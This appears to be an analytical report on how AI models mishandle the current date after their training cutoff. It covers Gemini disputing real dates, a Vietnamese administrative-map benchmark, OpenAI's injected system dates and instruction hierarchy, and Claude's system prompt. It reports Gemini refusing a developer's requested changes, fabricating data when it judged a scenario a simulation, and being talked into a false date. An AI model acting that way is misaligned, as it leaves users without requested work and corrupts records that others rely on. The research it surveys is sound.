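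In the Gemini 2.5 trace, the reasoning never listed "the user is right" as a possibility, so its starting odds were effectively zero and no amount of evidence could raise them. The hypothesis that the situation is a test has the opposite problem. A sufficiently elaborate test could contain anything, so every new article fits the hypothesis, as does the date in the prompt. But a hypothesis that fits any possible news doesn't predict any particular news. A simulated 2026 could have had any vice president, whereas in the real 2026 every newspaper names the same man.

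A model has some reason to suspect that it is being tested. Developers put models in invented situations, and the Stanford researchers wrote years as late as 2250 into system prompts. Such tests are a reason to doubt a date two centuries away, but not a date a year or so after the training cutoff, which is what nearly every ordinary user would give.

### Suspicion as a defense against manipulation

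People sometimes lie to AI assistants, and a false date can help them get around a rule. A reporter could claim that an embargo has ended, or a seventeen-year-old could claim that it is already next year. At the launch of Gemini 3, which Fortune (2025) covered, Google advertised the model as less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users whatever the facts, and as more resistant to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Training for these qualities may have contributed to the disputes about the date, but this is a guess.

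Suspicion works as a defense only if it stops more false dates than true ones. Gemini treated true dates from nearly every source as suspect, including the system prompt, which the developer or platform writes, and search results, which the user can't easily alter. But a false date that matched the model's own assumption would go unchallenged. For example, a model that already assumes it is 2024 would accept that date from a customer whose refund window closed long ago.

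Gemini could still be fooled even when it was suspicious about the date. One developer in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* shared a security camera picture, and the model disputed the correct year shown on it. The developer then played along and persuaded the model that it was April 2024 and that the pictures were coming from someone in 2025.

The best evidence in Gemini's defense is that it rejected the headlines when Karpathy supplied them but accepted them when he turned on search and a tool returned them, which is how a cautious system should rank the two sources. But Gemini could have been cautious without accusing him. It could have said that it could not confirm the date and continued on the assumption that he was right, since a wrong date would have had no consequences in a chat about the news. An assistant that checks ages, by contrast, has a reason to ask for a source that the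 customer does not control, even when the customer gives a date the model finds plausible.

### Applying rules in a supposed fiction

A model that treats 2026 as the premise of a story but still applies a rule as of 2026 reaches the same result as one that accepts the date. In December 2026, for example, it would say that a street trader's license that ended on August 31, 2026 had expired. Most of Kaufman's answers were right for this reason. The inequality in the first section predicts no error here, because the model applies the true date, even though it calls that date fictional in its reasoning.

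The danger is greater when the model can change code or data. In January 2026, a developer named raoul reported in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* that he had shown Gemini a picture of a log with a 2026 date. Gemini took the date for a bug, tried to fix it, and would not make the changes raoul had asked for. An agent that did this to a register of licenses would leave false expiry dates in it, and another program would then apply the rule wrongly even if its clock were correct.

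A model might also answer less carefully when it treats a case as made up. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool described asking Gemini to convert a website. The model offered to add references, but every link it gave was dead. It then explained why it had treated 2026 as the future. Models also invent links for other reasons, so the date may not have been the cause.

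In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind examined what Gemini does when its reasoning describes a situation as contrived. They used three sets of test scenarios. In one task, a clinic needs complete patient records for an audit, but some data are missing, and the model must decide whether to make them up. Another language model judged whether Gemini had acted ethically and what kind of situation its reasoning described.

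Gemini acted unethically less often than its average when it described the situation as a safety test or a trap, and more often when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation. In one case, it reasoned, "Or I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation." The researchers caution that this is an association and that they have no direct evidence that these descriptions caused the behavior. They also had fewer examples of simulations than of puzzles and safety tests, and none of the scenarios depended on a dispute about the year.

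Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a model will behave well if it takes every later date for a test. Its behavior may depend on what it thinks the test is for, and that guess is unstable. When Kaufman asked about surprising events in 2026, Gemini's reasoning included the possibilities of a wrong system clock, a request for predictions, a fictional setting and a testing mode. A model checking license applications might follow the rule exactly under one of these interpretations and fill in a missing date under another, and its operator could not tell in advance which it would do.

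### Google's advice to developers

Google now advises developers to tell Gemini what year it is. *プロンプト設計戦略* ("Prompt design strategies"), the Japanese version of its prompting guide, offers two passages to add to the system prompt of Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model in the family. One instructs the model to follow the current time provided when it writes search queries, and ends, "Remember it is 2026 this year." The other states that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Together they imply that at least eleven months have passed since the cutoff, which is a reason for the model to expect unfamiliar news.

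The first passage is itself time-dependent. Its earlier version gave the year as 2025, and an application that still contains the current version on January 1, 2027, will give the model the wrong year. Developers can avoid this by having their software insert the date from a clock. The passage also covers only how the model writes search queries, but the problem in Kaufman's examples arose later, when the model read the results.

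Google Cloud describes a related problem in its guide to Gemini 3. If a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for instance by stating that crabs have never existed, the model may fall back on its training data. Kaufman's search results seem to have had a similar effect, even though they were true. Google Cloud recommends telling the model to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth and not to use its own knowledge. That should stop arguments about the year, provided the text includes the date.

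However, the suggested wording causes a problem for many time-dependent rules because it also tells the model not to "assume or infer from the provided facts." Finding out whether a license has expired requires an inference from two dates. The same guide warns that broad instructions not to infer can make the model fail at basic logic and arithmetic. A developer who adopts the wording for an assistant that applies deadlines should remove the sentence forbidding inference and explicitly permit calculations with dates.

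Users disagree about how much stating the date helps. In *Time craziness from the past*, one developer wrote that Gemini 2.5 believed whatever date the system prompt gave, and another replied that even giving the day and hour did not work. Gemini 3 had the date in its prompt in both the newsletter case and Kaufman's, so a model may need an explanation as well as a date. A commenter on Kaufman's post proposed putting such an explanation in the specification.

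Later cutoffs should also help. Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose cutoff is March 2026 in some domains, has at least some knowledge of a year that Gemini 3 treated as fictional. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 still disputes the date. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026, but the complaints described here all concern earlier models. An absence of complaints could mean that Google has fixed the problem, or only that more applications now supply the date and turn on search. Repeating Karpathy's accidental experiment, with search off and a few recent articles attached, would help distinguish between these explanations.

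## Vietnam's 2025 reform and models that apply the old map

Unlike Gemini 3, which disputed the date, other models accept it but still apply the old version of a rule, even though they have learned that the rule changed. The clearest evidence comes from Vietnam, which redrew its administrative map on July 1, 2025.

### One legal change with official tables

Vietnam's National Assembly merged 52 of the country's 63 provinces and province-level cities into 23 new ones through its *Resolution on the reorganization of provincial-level administrative divisions* (2025). The other 11 were not merged, so Vietnam now has 34. A separate law abolished the districts, the tier between province and commune. International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, linked the overhaul to a wider effort by the Communist Party's general secretary, Tô Lâm, to improve the political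 system and economic efficiency.

The resolution took effect on June 12, 2025, the day it was adopted, but it kept the old local governments running until the new ones started work on July 1. From that day, addresses no longer included a district, and many places also had a new name. For example, Bến Nghé ward, District 1, Ho Chi Minh City became Sài Gòn ward, Ho Chi Minh City.

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses the reform to test language models. The reform suits this because a single date separates the old answers from the new ones, and official tables give the new answers. Vietnam's National Statistics Office lists the old communes and wards that make up each new one. Phan and Nguyen compared this list with an independently built one, and the two agreed on 10,564 of 10,565 pairs. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is out of date, a judgment that *LLMLagBench* got wrong for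 the lead limit.

Places that the reform left unchanged serve as controls. A model that gets only the changed places wrong is probably using the old map, while one that gets both kinds wrong may just be bad at Vietnamese geography. The controls can also reveal the opposite mistake, in which a model is told that time has passed and gives a new answer for a place that never changed.

The full benchmark has 7,995 questions of seven types, from the number of provinces to the conversion of whole addresses. Many fall into four groups, according to whether the province changed, the ward changed, both did or neither did. (Phan and Nguyen call every unit at the lowest level a ward, including rural communes.) Mù Cả in Lai Châu province did not change, while Ngọc Long kept its name but moved from Hà Giang province to Tuyên Quang. Only 12 models answered the full set. The main results come from shorter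 sets that Phan and Nguyen gave to 67 models.

### Three forms of one question

One of the benchmark's examples is Hòa Hiệp, a rural commune in the Xuyên Mộc district of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province. The reform merged that province into an enlarged Ho Chi Minh City of 14 million people. Translated from Vietnamese, the three forms of the question are:

- **No cue.** Which province or city is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province in?
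- **A date.** As of [a month and year after the reform], which province or city is it in?
- **The reform named.** After the 2025 reorganization of administrative units, which province or city is it in?

The correct answer is Ho Chi Minh City each time. A reply of only "Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu" is an old-only answer, meaning it gives the outdated fact without mentioning the change.

The third form tests whether a model knows about the reform. Phan and Nguyen used 80 wards like Hòa Hiệp, whose province had merged into one with a different name. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of the wards when the question named the reform. They wrote this threshold down after a pilot but before scoring the final runs.

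Naming the reform also lets a model guess that a province has merged with its neighbor. MiniMax-M3 gave the new province for none of the wards without a cue, for 43% with the reform named, and for almost none with only a date, which doesn't mention a merger. MiniMax-M3 missed the threshold, but a model that barely passed could have guessed some of its answers. Phan and Nguyen therefore treat the date as the better measure of what a model can recall.

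### What the models that knew the reform answered

At least 20 of the 67 models passed the test for knowledge of the reform. The number could be higher, because three other models returned too many empty answers to be scored. Of the 26 models that Phan and Nguyen ran on their own or rented machines, all with at most 35 billion parameters, only Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B passed.

Without a cue in the question, 14 of the 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. The other six ranged from 24% for GPT-6-Luna to 55% for Muse-Glimmer, whose software adds the date to every conversation. Adding a date to the question brought six models to 100%, and naming the reform brought eight to 100%.

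Some models needed more than a date. When the prompt included one, the share of answers giving only the old province fell to 19% or less for every model except Claude Haiku 5.5 (62%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (54%). Haiku gave only the new province for 20% of the wards when the prompt included a date and for 78% when it named the reform. Letting Haiku reason before answering raised the 20% to 94%.

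The 11% figure makes some models look worse than they are, because it counts only answers that name the new province alone, and several Claude models name both. Without a cue, Claude Fable 5.1 named the new province alone for 2% of the wards, but 86% of its answers mentioned it, usually after the old one. The other 14% named only the old province, as did all of GPT-5.5's answers. A person reading an answer from Fable that names both would learn about the change, but a program that takes the first name it finds would usually get the old province.

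The Hòa Hiệp question mentions a district that no longer exists, so a model could reasonably take it as a question about the old map. To test this, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their current names and left out the district. For names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek still gave only the old province 82% of the time, and Haiku 5.5 did so 49% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first. The mention of the old district may therefore explain Opus's and Fable's old answers, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek's or Haiku's.

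A model can also learn the main changes in a legal reform without learning the details that someone filling in a form needs. GPT-6 could name the province that replaced each old one, but even when the prompt named the reform, it gave the correct new ward only 40% of the time. DeepSeek and Haiku gave the correct new province for most wards, but the correct new ward for at most 4% of those that had been renamed.

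### Where the date goes

These three forms put the date in the question, but an operator would normally put it in the system prompt or let the model look it up with a tool. Phan and Nguyen compared these options using a version of the question that leaves out the old province, so that a model can't copy it. For Hòa Hiệp, that version would name only the commune and Xuyên Mộc district. The percentages below are for all the wards tested, not just Hòa Hiệp.

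| What the model receives | Reasoning | Old-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | off or on | 78–100% in every model compared |
| "Today is [date]" in the system prompt | off | 68–100% in 10 of 12 models; 19% and 31% in the other two |
| "Today is [date]" in the system prompt | on | 70–78% in GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% in GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of [date]" at the start of the question | off | 10–86% in seven of eight models; 1% in Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
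| "As of [date]" at the start of the question | on | none in seven of eight models; 31% in Muse-Glimmer |
| The result of a date tool | off | 69–99% |
| A date tool and an instruction to call it | on | 29% in GPT-6-Luna, the only model tested this way |

A model that knows about the reform will usually still place Hòa Hiệp in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu if today's date is in its system prompt and it answers without reasoning. If the question begins with the date and the model reasons first, it will almost always say Ho Chi Minh City.

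These two cases differ in wording as well as position, so Phan and Nguyen also swapped the phrases. Moving "Today is [date]" from the system prompt into the question reduced old-only answers in six of eight models, by 14 to 76 percentage points. Moving "as of" from the question into the system prompt, as an instruction, helped only three models and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse. Position therefore has an effect separate from that of wording. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may interpret a date in the system prompt as the current date and a date in the question as the period being asked about.

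Phan and Nguyen designed all of these comparisons, as well as the old-only measure, after seeing the main results. Most of the figures come from one run on 80 wards, which belonged to only 24 of the old provinces. A result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and the sample is too small to detect differences much below 20 points. Repeating some runs changed the totals by up to 10 points. For most models, the advantage of "as of" in the question is larger than this variation. It also held for all six models that Phan and Nguyen tested without reasoning on 300 wards, though the gain for Tencent's HY4 was only 12 points.

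The system prompt affected some models' answers. Muse-Glimmer's software starts each conversation with a block containing the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date. When Phan and Nguyen removed the block, the share of wards for which the model gave only the new province fell from 55% to 9%. When the question included the old province, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old province in 6% of its answers if it had no date, and in at least 80% if the system prompt gave the date as January 1, 2025, when the old province was still correct. Most of the other models gave the old province with or without the January date, so their answers don't show that they used it.

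### Date tools that models did not call

A date tool can help only if the model calls it. Phan and Nguyen gave six models a function that returns the current date, but turned reasoning off and didn't tell the models to use it. Five never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province every time.

These models may not have recognized that the answer depended on the date. The question "which province is Hòa Hiệp in?" doesn't mention time, and for most places the answer hasn't changed for decades. Models are better at recognizing that they need the date when the task is scheduling. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents reliably checked the clock but often still told users to prepare for an appointment that had passed.

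Giving the model the date did not help much either. When the conversation already contained the clock tool's result, or an earlier message had given the date, 69% to 99% of answers still used only the old map. An operator can't conclude from a successful clock call in the log that the date affected the answer.

Phan and Nguyen also had DeepSeek rewrite each question with the date in mind before another model answered it. This reduced old-only answers in all six models tested. But DeepSeek added the old province as a fact to 7 of the 80 questions, and accuracy on unchanged places fell by 8 to 12 points.

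Adding a date to the question had a similar side effect in two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3. When a ward was in a province that had kept its name, they began assigning it to a neighboring province, and their accuracy on these wards fell by about 20 points. An assistant with the same tendency might invent an amendment to an unchanged deadline when it is told that it is now 2026. Anyone who adds dates to questions should also test the assistant on rules that have stayed the same.

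### How an old fact can win over a newer one

The Vietnamese results show that the newer fact can be in the model and still lose. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this a parametric temporal conflict ("parametric" refers to knowledge stored in the weights). A model has such a conflict over a question q if

P(old | q) > P(new | q), but P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c),

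where c is a cue that names a date. Without the cue the old answer is more probable, and with it the new answer is much more probable.

Hossain and colleagues took 8,746 changes of office, such as a new chief executive or head of state, from the public database Wikidata. They compared the probabilities that four base models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave to the old and new names. They kept a case only if the new name averaged a probability of at least about 5% per word piece when the question included a date, to leave out successors the model had never learned about. Of the remaining cases, 4.1% to 10.3% were conflicts, depending on the model.

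Those rates are far below the Vietnamese ones, but the two studies measured different things. Hossain and colleagues compared two supplied names and did not count what the models wrote. The changes they studied also went back as far as 2010, so training data had often had years to catch up. The Vietnamese reform was recent, and decades of text used the old map. Phan and Nguyen did not examine any training data, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

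In the conflict cases, putting a date before the question made the new name more probable 61% to 81% of the time. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact did so only 15% to 42% of the time. This comparison is biased toward the date, because Hossain and colleagues had selected cases by whether a slightly different date phrase worked on them. *ViAdminShift* avoids this bias by selecting models on their answers when the question named the reform, so its results for the date are better evidence that a date alone can get a model to give the newer fact.

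Hossain and colleagues also copied a model's internal state at the end of the dated question into its processing of the undated one. Doing this at a single layer switched the preferred name in 72% to 85% of conflict cases. Their detector, which read the model's internal state to find conflicts automatically, scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Developers can't yet rely on such a signal to decide which questions need a date.

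Research on temporal anchors, the dates in a prompt that select one fact among several, helps explain why a general representation of the date may not be enough. Niwa and colleagues tested whether naming a year, such as 2010, adds the same signal whichever person or team the sentence is about. They estimated that signal from some people and teams and applied it to another, but it produced at most about a quarter of the full effect, so the model has to combine the year with each name separately.

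One of the two routes that Niwa and colleagues traced works only if the year comes before the name, because these models process text from left to right. A date in the system prompt also comes before the name, so word order can't explain why it had so little effect in the Vietnamese tests. The weak effect remains unexplained, but it resembles a result from van Adrichem and colleagues, whose system prompts changed a small model's answer about the year more easily than its choice of tense.

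### Knowing the date, knowing the rule and using it

As the lead limits in the first section showed, an assistant can lack the date or the new rule. It can also have both and fail to combine them. Experiments have isolated each of these failures.

A model that has the date can still get the law wrong if it doesn't have the current rule. In a German study, *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested two models on 115 questions about statutes that changed after the models' cutoffs. Each question included the relevant date. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the requirement for a signed letter ended on January 1. Without access to sources, GPT-5.1 never declined to answer. It reached the right outcome 40% of the time, but its legal reasoning was never fully correct. Many of the questions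 had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing could account for much of that 40%.

When Prior and colleagues supplied only the versions of each statute in force on the date in question, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 83% of the time. In the Vietnamese tests, seven small models that didn't know about the reform answered 71% to 98% of questions correctly when given a passage about the new map. Adding an old passage from the same kind of source made 14% to 30% of their answers outdated, and labeling both passages with their dates recovered at most 4 percentage points. Removing the old version is safer than relying on a small model to compare dates.

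The models that gave the new province once the question included a date already had the rule and lacked only the date, or a reason to consider it. GPT-5.5 shows the third kind of failure. It had the day's date in all seven of Phan and Nguyen's checks, probably because the service they used had inserted it without showing them, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found with GPT-5.1. It also had information about the reform. Yet without a cue in the question, all its answers gave only the old province. More reliable access to the date or a later knowledge cutoff would not have supplied anything it was missing.

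Models that know both versions of a law can also wrongly apply the newer one. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases and asked which provisions applied. China replaced several statutes with a Civil Code in 2021, but the older statutes still govern many earlier events. The models could tell which law a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time. They scored above 0.70 out of 1 on cases governed by the Civil Code but below 0.25 on cases governed by the older statutes, mostly because they cited the Civil Code instead.

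The Civil Code had been in force for years when developers trained these models. A model may default to whichever version of the law appears most often in its training data, which would fit both the Chinese and the Vietnamese results, but neither study tested this. Huang and colleagues found that a short reminder to consider the timing of events and retroactivity helped most of the models, even without identifying which law applied. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved only to about 0.1.

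Developers who test for only one of these failures can misjudge an assistant. If their questions don't mention the reform, they may conclude that GPT-5.5 wasn't trained on it and spend money on retraining. The model will pass if every question names the reform, but users who type in an old address will still get the old province.

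## OpenAI's inserted dates and the question of which date governs

GPT-5.5 had the day's date in the Vietnamese tests although Phan and Nguyen had not supplied it. When a developer's program sends a request to a model through OpenAI's API, OpenAI can add text to the request before the model reads it. This usually helps, because the model gets a date it would otherwise lack. It causes problems when the added date is wrong or when the developer wants the model to use a different one.

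### What OpenAI adds to a request

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes system messages, which OpenAI writes, from developer messages, which come from whoever built the application. Developers may not know that a system message exists or what it contains.

An OpenAI employee explained one such addition in the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*. The company was adding a sentence with the knowledge cutoff to every request to GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model. Without it, the employee wrote, the model could not identify its cutoff and made more mistakes about the past year's events. OpenAI added the sentence itself because not all developers would have read documentation asking them to do so, and the extra text cost little. The employee conceded that OpenAI should have documented the change, and said its general aim for the API was to leave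 developers in control, including the freedom to make mistakes.

That is a good reason to state a cutoff, provided the cutoff is right. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, the forum user dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its system prompt as the source, and would not confirm later facts. Another user got news from the model up to June 2025 without web search. A third reproduced the problem, promised to raise it with the team, and pointed to documentation that gives the cutoff as August 31, 2025.

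These are users' reports, and models are unreliable sources on their own cutoffs. If the reports are right, the cutoff date OpenAI inserted was fourteen months too early. The German rule requiring a signed letter to object to an eviction ended during those months, on January 1, 2025, so GPT-5.4 could have learned the new rule and still declined to state it. A stated cutoff that is too late does more harm, because the model may present an old rule as current, whereas one that is too early gives it a reason to search.

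### A developer who needed a fixed date

In February 2026, a developer complained in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* that the inserted date interfered with tests of a scheduling agent. Each test included search results from a particular day, and the agent had to work out the best next date, so the test made sense only if the agent treated that day as the present.

To show the problem, the developer told four models to "Behave as though today's date is 2026-02-06" and asked them for the date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models answered February 6. GPT-5 mini answered February 12, the date in the system message, and noted that it was following that message over the developer's conflicting instruction.

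The developer posted only one answer from each model. GPT-5.2's notes also contain no mention of a conflict, so it is unclear whether the model used the developer's date over another or had only that date.

The developer's objection holds either way. A test that contains two dates partly measures how a model handles the contradiction, which was not the task. The developer asked OpenAI for a way to remove or override the inserted date. Someone else in the thread posted what they described as OpenAI's hidden text for GPT-5.2, which sets defaults for formatting, length and tone and lets developers explicitly override them. Letting developers override the date in the same way would have met the request.

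### Dates that come with open models

People who run an open model themselves control the whole prompt, but they can still send a date without meaning to. These models come with a chat template, code that puts messages into the model's format. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined six models' templates, all of which add a stated cutoff and a date. Five take the date from the computer's clock, but Llama 3.1's template uses July 26, 2024, unless the calling program supplies another.

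On December 1, 2026, an assistant that relies on this default is more than two years behind. If someone asks about the street trader's license that ended on August 31, the default date gives the assistant an explicit reason to call the license valid. Leaving the date out would be better, because the model could then at least allow for the time since its cutoff.

Outdated software can have the same effect. Llama 3.2's template normally takes the date from the system clock, but with older versions of a common software library it falls back to the same day in July 2024. Zahran and colleagues found that date in a public leaderboard's records of a test run on September 27, 2024.

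They also list June 2024 as the cutoff in the template of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.4 gave the same month, so its wrong cutoff may come from a line that OpenAI carried over from an older model. Nobody in dmarkin's thread confirmed this.

### How much the date changes test scores

A test developer has reason to keep the date constant even when no question involves time. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only the date, GPT-OSS-120B's math scores on its best and worst days of the year differed by 14 points. Across the nine models, the average difference was about 8 points on math and 2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

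OpenAI's inserted date may have a similar effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 every day for a week in December 2025 with an empty system prompt, and its scores varied by up to 4 points. The largest change, on a 198-question test, amounted to about eight answers. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. This suggests that the date caused the variation, although OpenAI could have changed something else on its servers between days.

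Rewording the system prompt changed the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 about as much as the date did, so the effect is not specific to dates. The answers that changed were mostly low-confidence ones, with an average probability of 42%, compared with 84% for the answers that stayed the same. Asking the model to reason step by step made its scores vary more, because a different word near the start of the reasoning can lead to a different argument.

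Total scores also understate how much the answers change. When Zahran and colleagues compared randomly chosen dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong, but the score moved by only 2.3 points because most of the switches canceled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Changing how many requests the hardware processes together had about the same effect, but the date changes every night without anyone touching the settings. A company testing a refund assistant could therefore see the assistant's verdict on a borderline case change overnight for reasons unrelated to the refund window.

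The runs repeated exactly when the date and all other settings were fixed. None of the eleven testing programs that Zahran and colleagues audited fixes the date by default. They also read 16 published papers that used models whose templates insert the current date, and none reported the date.

Setting an artificial date can itself do harm, but only in extreme cases. Zahran and colleagues used an automated search for disruptive dates and found one in the year 3846 that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of general knowledge by 36.5 points. The Llama models often refused to answer under such dates, citing a mismatch between the year and their December 2023 cutoff. No date between 2024 and 2026 caused a statistically significant loss in any model.

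### Sending a model back before its cutoff

A fixed date was enough for the scheduling test because all four models had finished training before February 6, 2026, and so had no training data about the following days. If a developer picks a date before a model's training cutoff, the model must also ignore what it has learned about later events.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can achieve this. They told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 that their knowledge ended in an earlier year. On direct questions, such as who the US president is, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. On words that have gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok," the success rate was 70%. This second figure is generous because even a slight shift toward the old meaning counted as a success.

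The prompts mostly failed when the later event affected the answer only indirectly, succeeding on 19.2% of such questions. For example, a model told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as scheduled. If it answers 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic. Models that reason before answering did much better but still often drew on later events. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of these questions, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%.

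*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) points out that most other ways of making a model forget require access to its weights. OpenAI's API customers do not have that access. If a law firm tells a model that the year is 2019 and asks how a dispute would have ended, the model may give the right date and the old statute, yet still favor the side that won in a 2022 ruling. A developer who wants to test both sides of a rule change would do better to choose a change made after the model's cutoff and supply the text of both versions.

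### The order of authority

OpenAI's specification ranks instructions by where they come from. The order used to run from platform through developer to user, with system messages on the same level as the platform. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company renamed the top level "root" and placed it above system messages. The order is now:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that nothing in a conversation can override.
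2. System: rules set by OpenAI, including those in its system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that the context alone can displace.

The output of tools has no authority by default, and neither does quoted text.

GPT-5 mini applied this order literally when it preferred OpenAI's date to the developer's. But the order ranks instructions, and "today is February 12" is a statement of fact. An instruction to behave as though it were February 6 does not contradict it. Under the Model Spec, the model should set aside a developer's instruction only if it conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher one. OpenAI said it added a cutoff to GPT-4o mini for convenience, and it probably adds the date for the same reason. Nothing suggests that it meant to prevent simulations, so February 6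 was the better answer.

Choosing between conflicting claims by the authority of their source can also produce mistakes. A clock tool has no authority to give a model orders, but its reading is better evidence of the date than a year a developer typed into a prompt long ago. GPT-5.4's stated cutoff was wrong even though it apparently came from OpenAI, which is near the top of the order of authority. The Model Spec exempts models from following instructions they suspect are mistaken, and the same principle would work for dates and cutoffs.

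### Which version of the Model Spec applies

A model must follow the version of the Model Spec that it was trained on and ignore all earlier and later ones. Under this clause, the right version stays the same for as long as the model is in use, so doubt about the current date doesn't affect which one it should follow. For a statute, the model needs the date of the events in question to know which version applies.

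The disadvantage is that publishing a better version does not change models already in service. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training may lag behind updates. OpenAI can send a new system-level rule in a system message, but a system message cannot override a root rule. A fixed year in a root rule would stay in force until OpenAI retrained or replaced the model.

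One root-level section does require an assistant to keep track of time. When the assistant acts on its own, for example by booking a trip, it must work within an agreed scope that includes a shutdown timer, and it must stop when the time runs out. If it misjudges the date, it could stop too early or continue after its permission has ended.

OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The release notes list clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits." Either could apply to a wrong date or an outdated rule, but the notes don't mention wrong dates or outdated rules. They also list no change to the order of authority or the version clause.

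### When someone else depends on the date

In a simulation or test, the developer's date should govern because no outsider relies on the answer. A developer who wants to find out in November how an assistant will handle a rule that changes in January has to set the date forward. Repeating a test exactly also requires keeping its date fixed.

One objection is that a model can't be sure it is in a test, since a live service could contain the same instruction. The Model Spec partly answers this by saying that a model should assume its actions have real effects unless explicitly told otherwise, even if it is probably in a simulation. An agent told that the date is February 6 should plan from that date but still assume that the emails it sends will be delivered.

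It is less clear that the developer's date should govern a rule that protects someone outside the conversation. In one Model Spec example, a developer tells the model that it is a library assistant and may output any book in full. The model should still refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book, because respect for creators' rights outranks the developer's instructions. Suppose the same developer writes, "Behave as though today's date is January 1, 2100." By then the copyright in most of today's books will have expired. If that date governed, a developer could use it to get around a rule that no developer may override directly. Even if the request were only a test, the author's book would still be copied while under copyright. The developer could test the rule just as well by asking whether the book would be out of copyright in 2100.

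The Irish lead limit raises the same problem with a date that is too early. An employer's software gives the model the date April 1, 2026, when the limit was still 70 micrograms, and submits a worker's result of 40 from this week. Under that date the worker may keep working, although the limit has been 30 since April 10. The worker did not choose the date and will probably never see it. The employer may not be dishonest, since a programmer may have left a test line in the live system, where the date falls further behind each day. The model could catch the mistake if it took OpenAI's inserted date into account.

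There is also a serious case for using the developer's date. An inspector reviewing a blood test from March 2026 needs the limit that applied in March, and a model that used the present date would get the case wrong. The date OpenAI inserts can also be wrong, or a day off for someone in another time zone, which is enough to misjudge whether an embargo has ended. A dishonest employer could enter a false blood level as easily as a false date, so distrusting the employer's date protects the worker mainly against mistakes. OpenAI also does not want its models to take it upon themselves to enforce the law.

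These arguments show that a developer should be free to choose the date a question is about, but not that the developer can decide what day it is for the worker. In a review of old records, the assistant can report that a level of 40 was within the limit on April 1 and add that the limit is now 30. If the software is about to clear someone for work today, the assistant should point out that the two dates conflict and leave the clearance undecided until someone confirms the right one. The employer loses a few minutes if the developer's date is correct, and the delay keeps the worker from further exposure to lead if it is wrong.

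## Claude's system prompt, with its stated cutoff and fixed copyright year

Anthropic publishes much of the text it puts before conversations in its Claude apps, whereas OpenAI does not publish the text it adds to developers' requests. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, appears in English on Anthropic's German documentation page *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). One paragraph covers how the model should handle the time since its cutoff. Another lets the model reproduce old song lyrics and poems, but this rule depends on a year that was already out of date when Anthropic published the prompt.

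The published text is only part of what the model reads. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index to these pages, the company publishes one version for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off, while chats with search turned on use other versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reports that Fable 5.1 described further blocks of instructions that depend on which features are on.

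### An expert from June 2026

Near the end of the prompt, Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 that its reliable knowledge stops at the end of June 2026. The model should answer as a highly informed person in that month would answer someone from a later date. The app fills in the later date.

This comparison should prevent the mistake Gemini 3 made when it assumed the current date was its cutoff date. An expert from June who knows they are talking to someone in December expects unfamiliar news and has no reason to call it fake.

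However, the comparison describes what the model knows without specifying which date to use in calculations. An expert in June would say that the street trader's license, which ends on August 31, 2026, is valid, but would call it expired if they knew the trader was asking in December. Anthropic presumably wants the second answer, but a model that gives more weight to "in Jun 2026" than to the later date could give the first.

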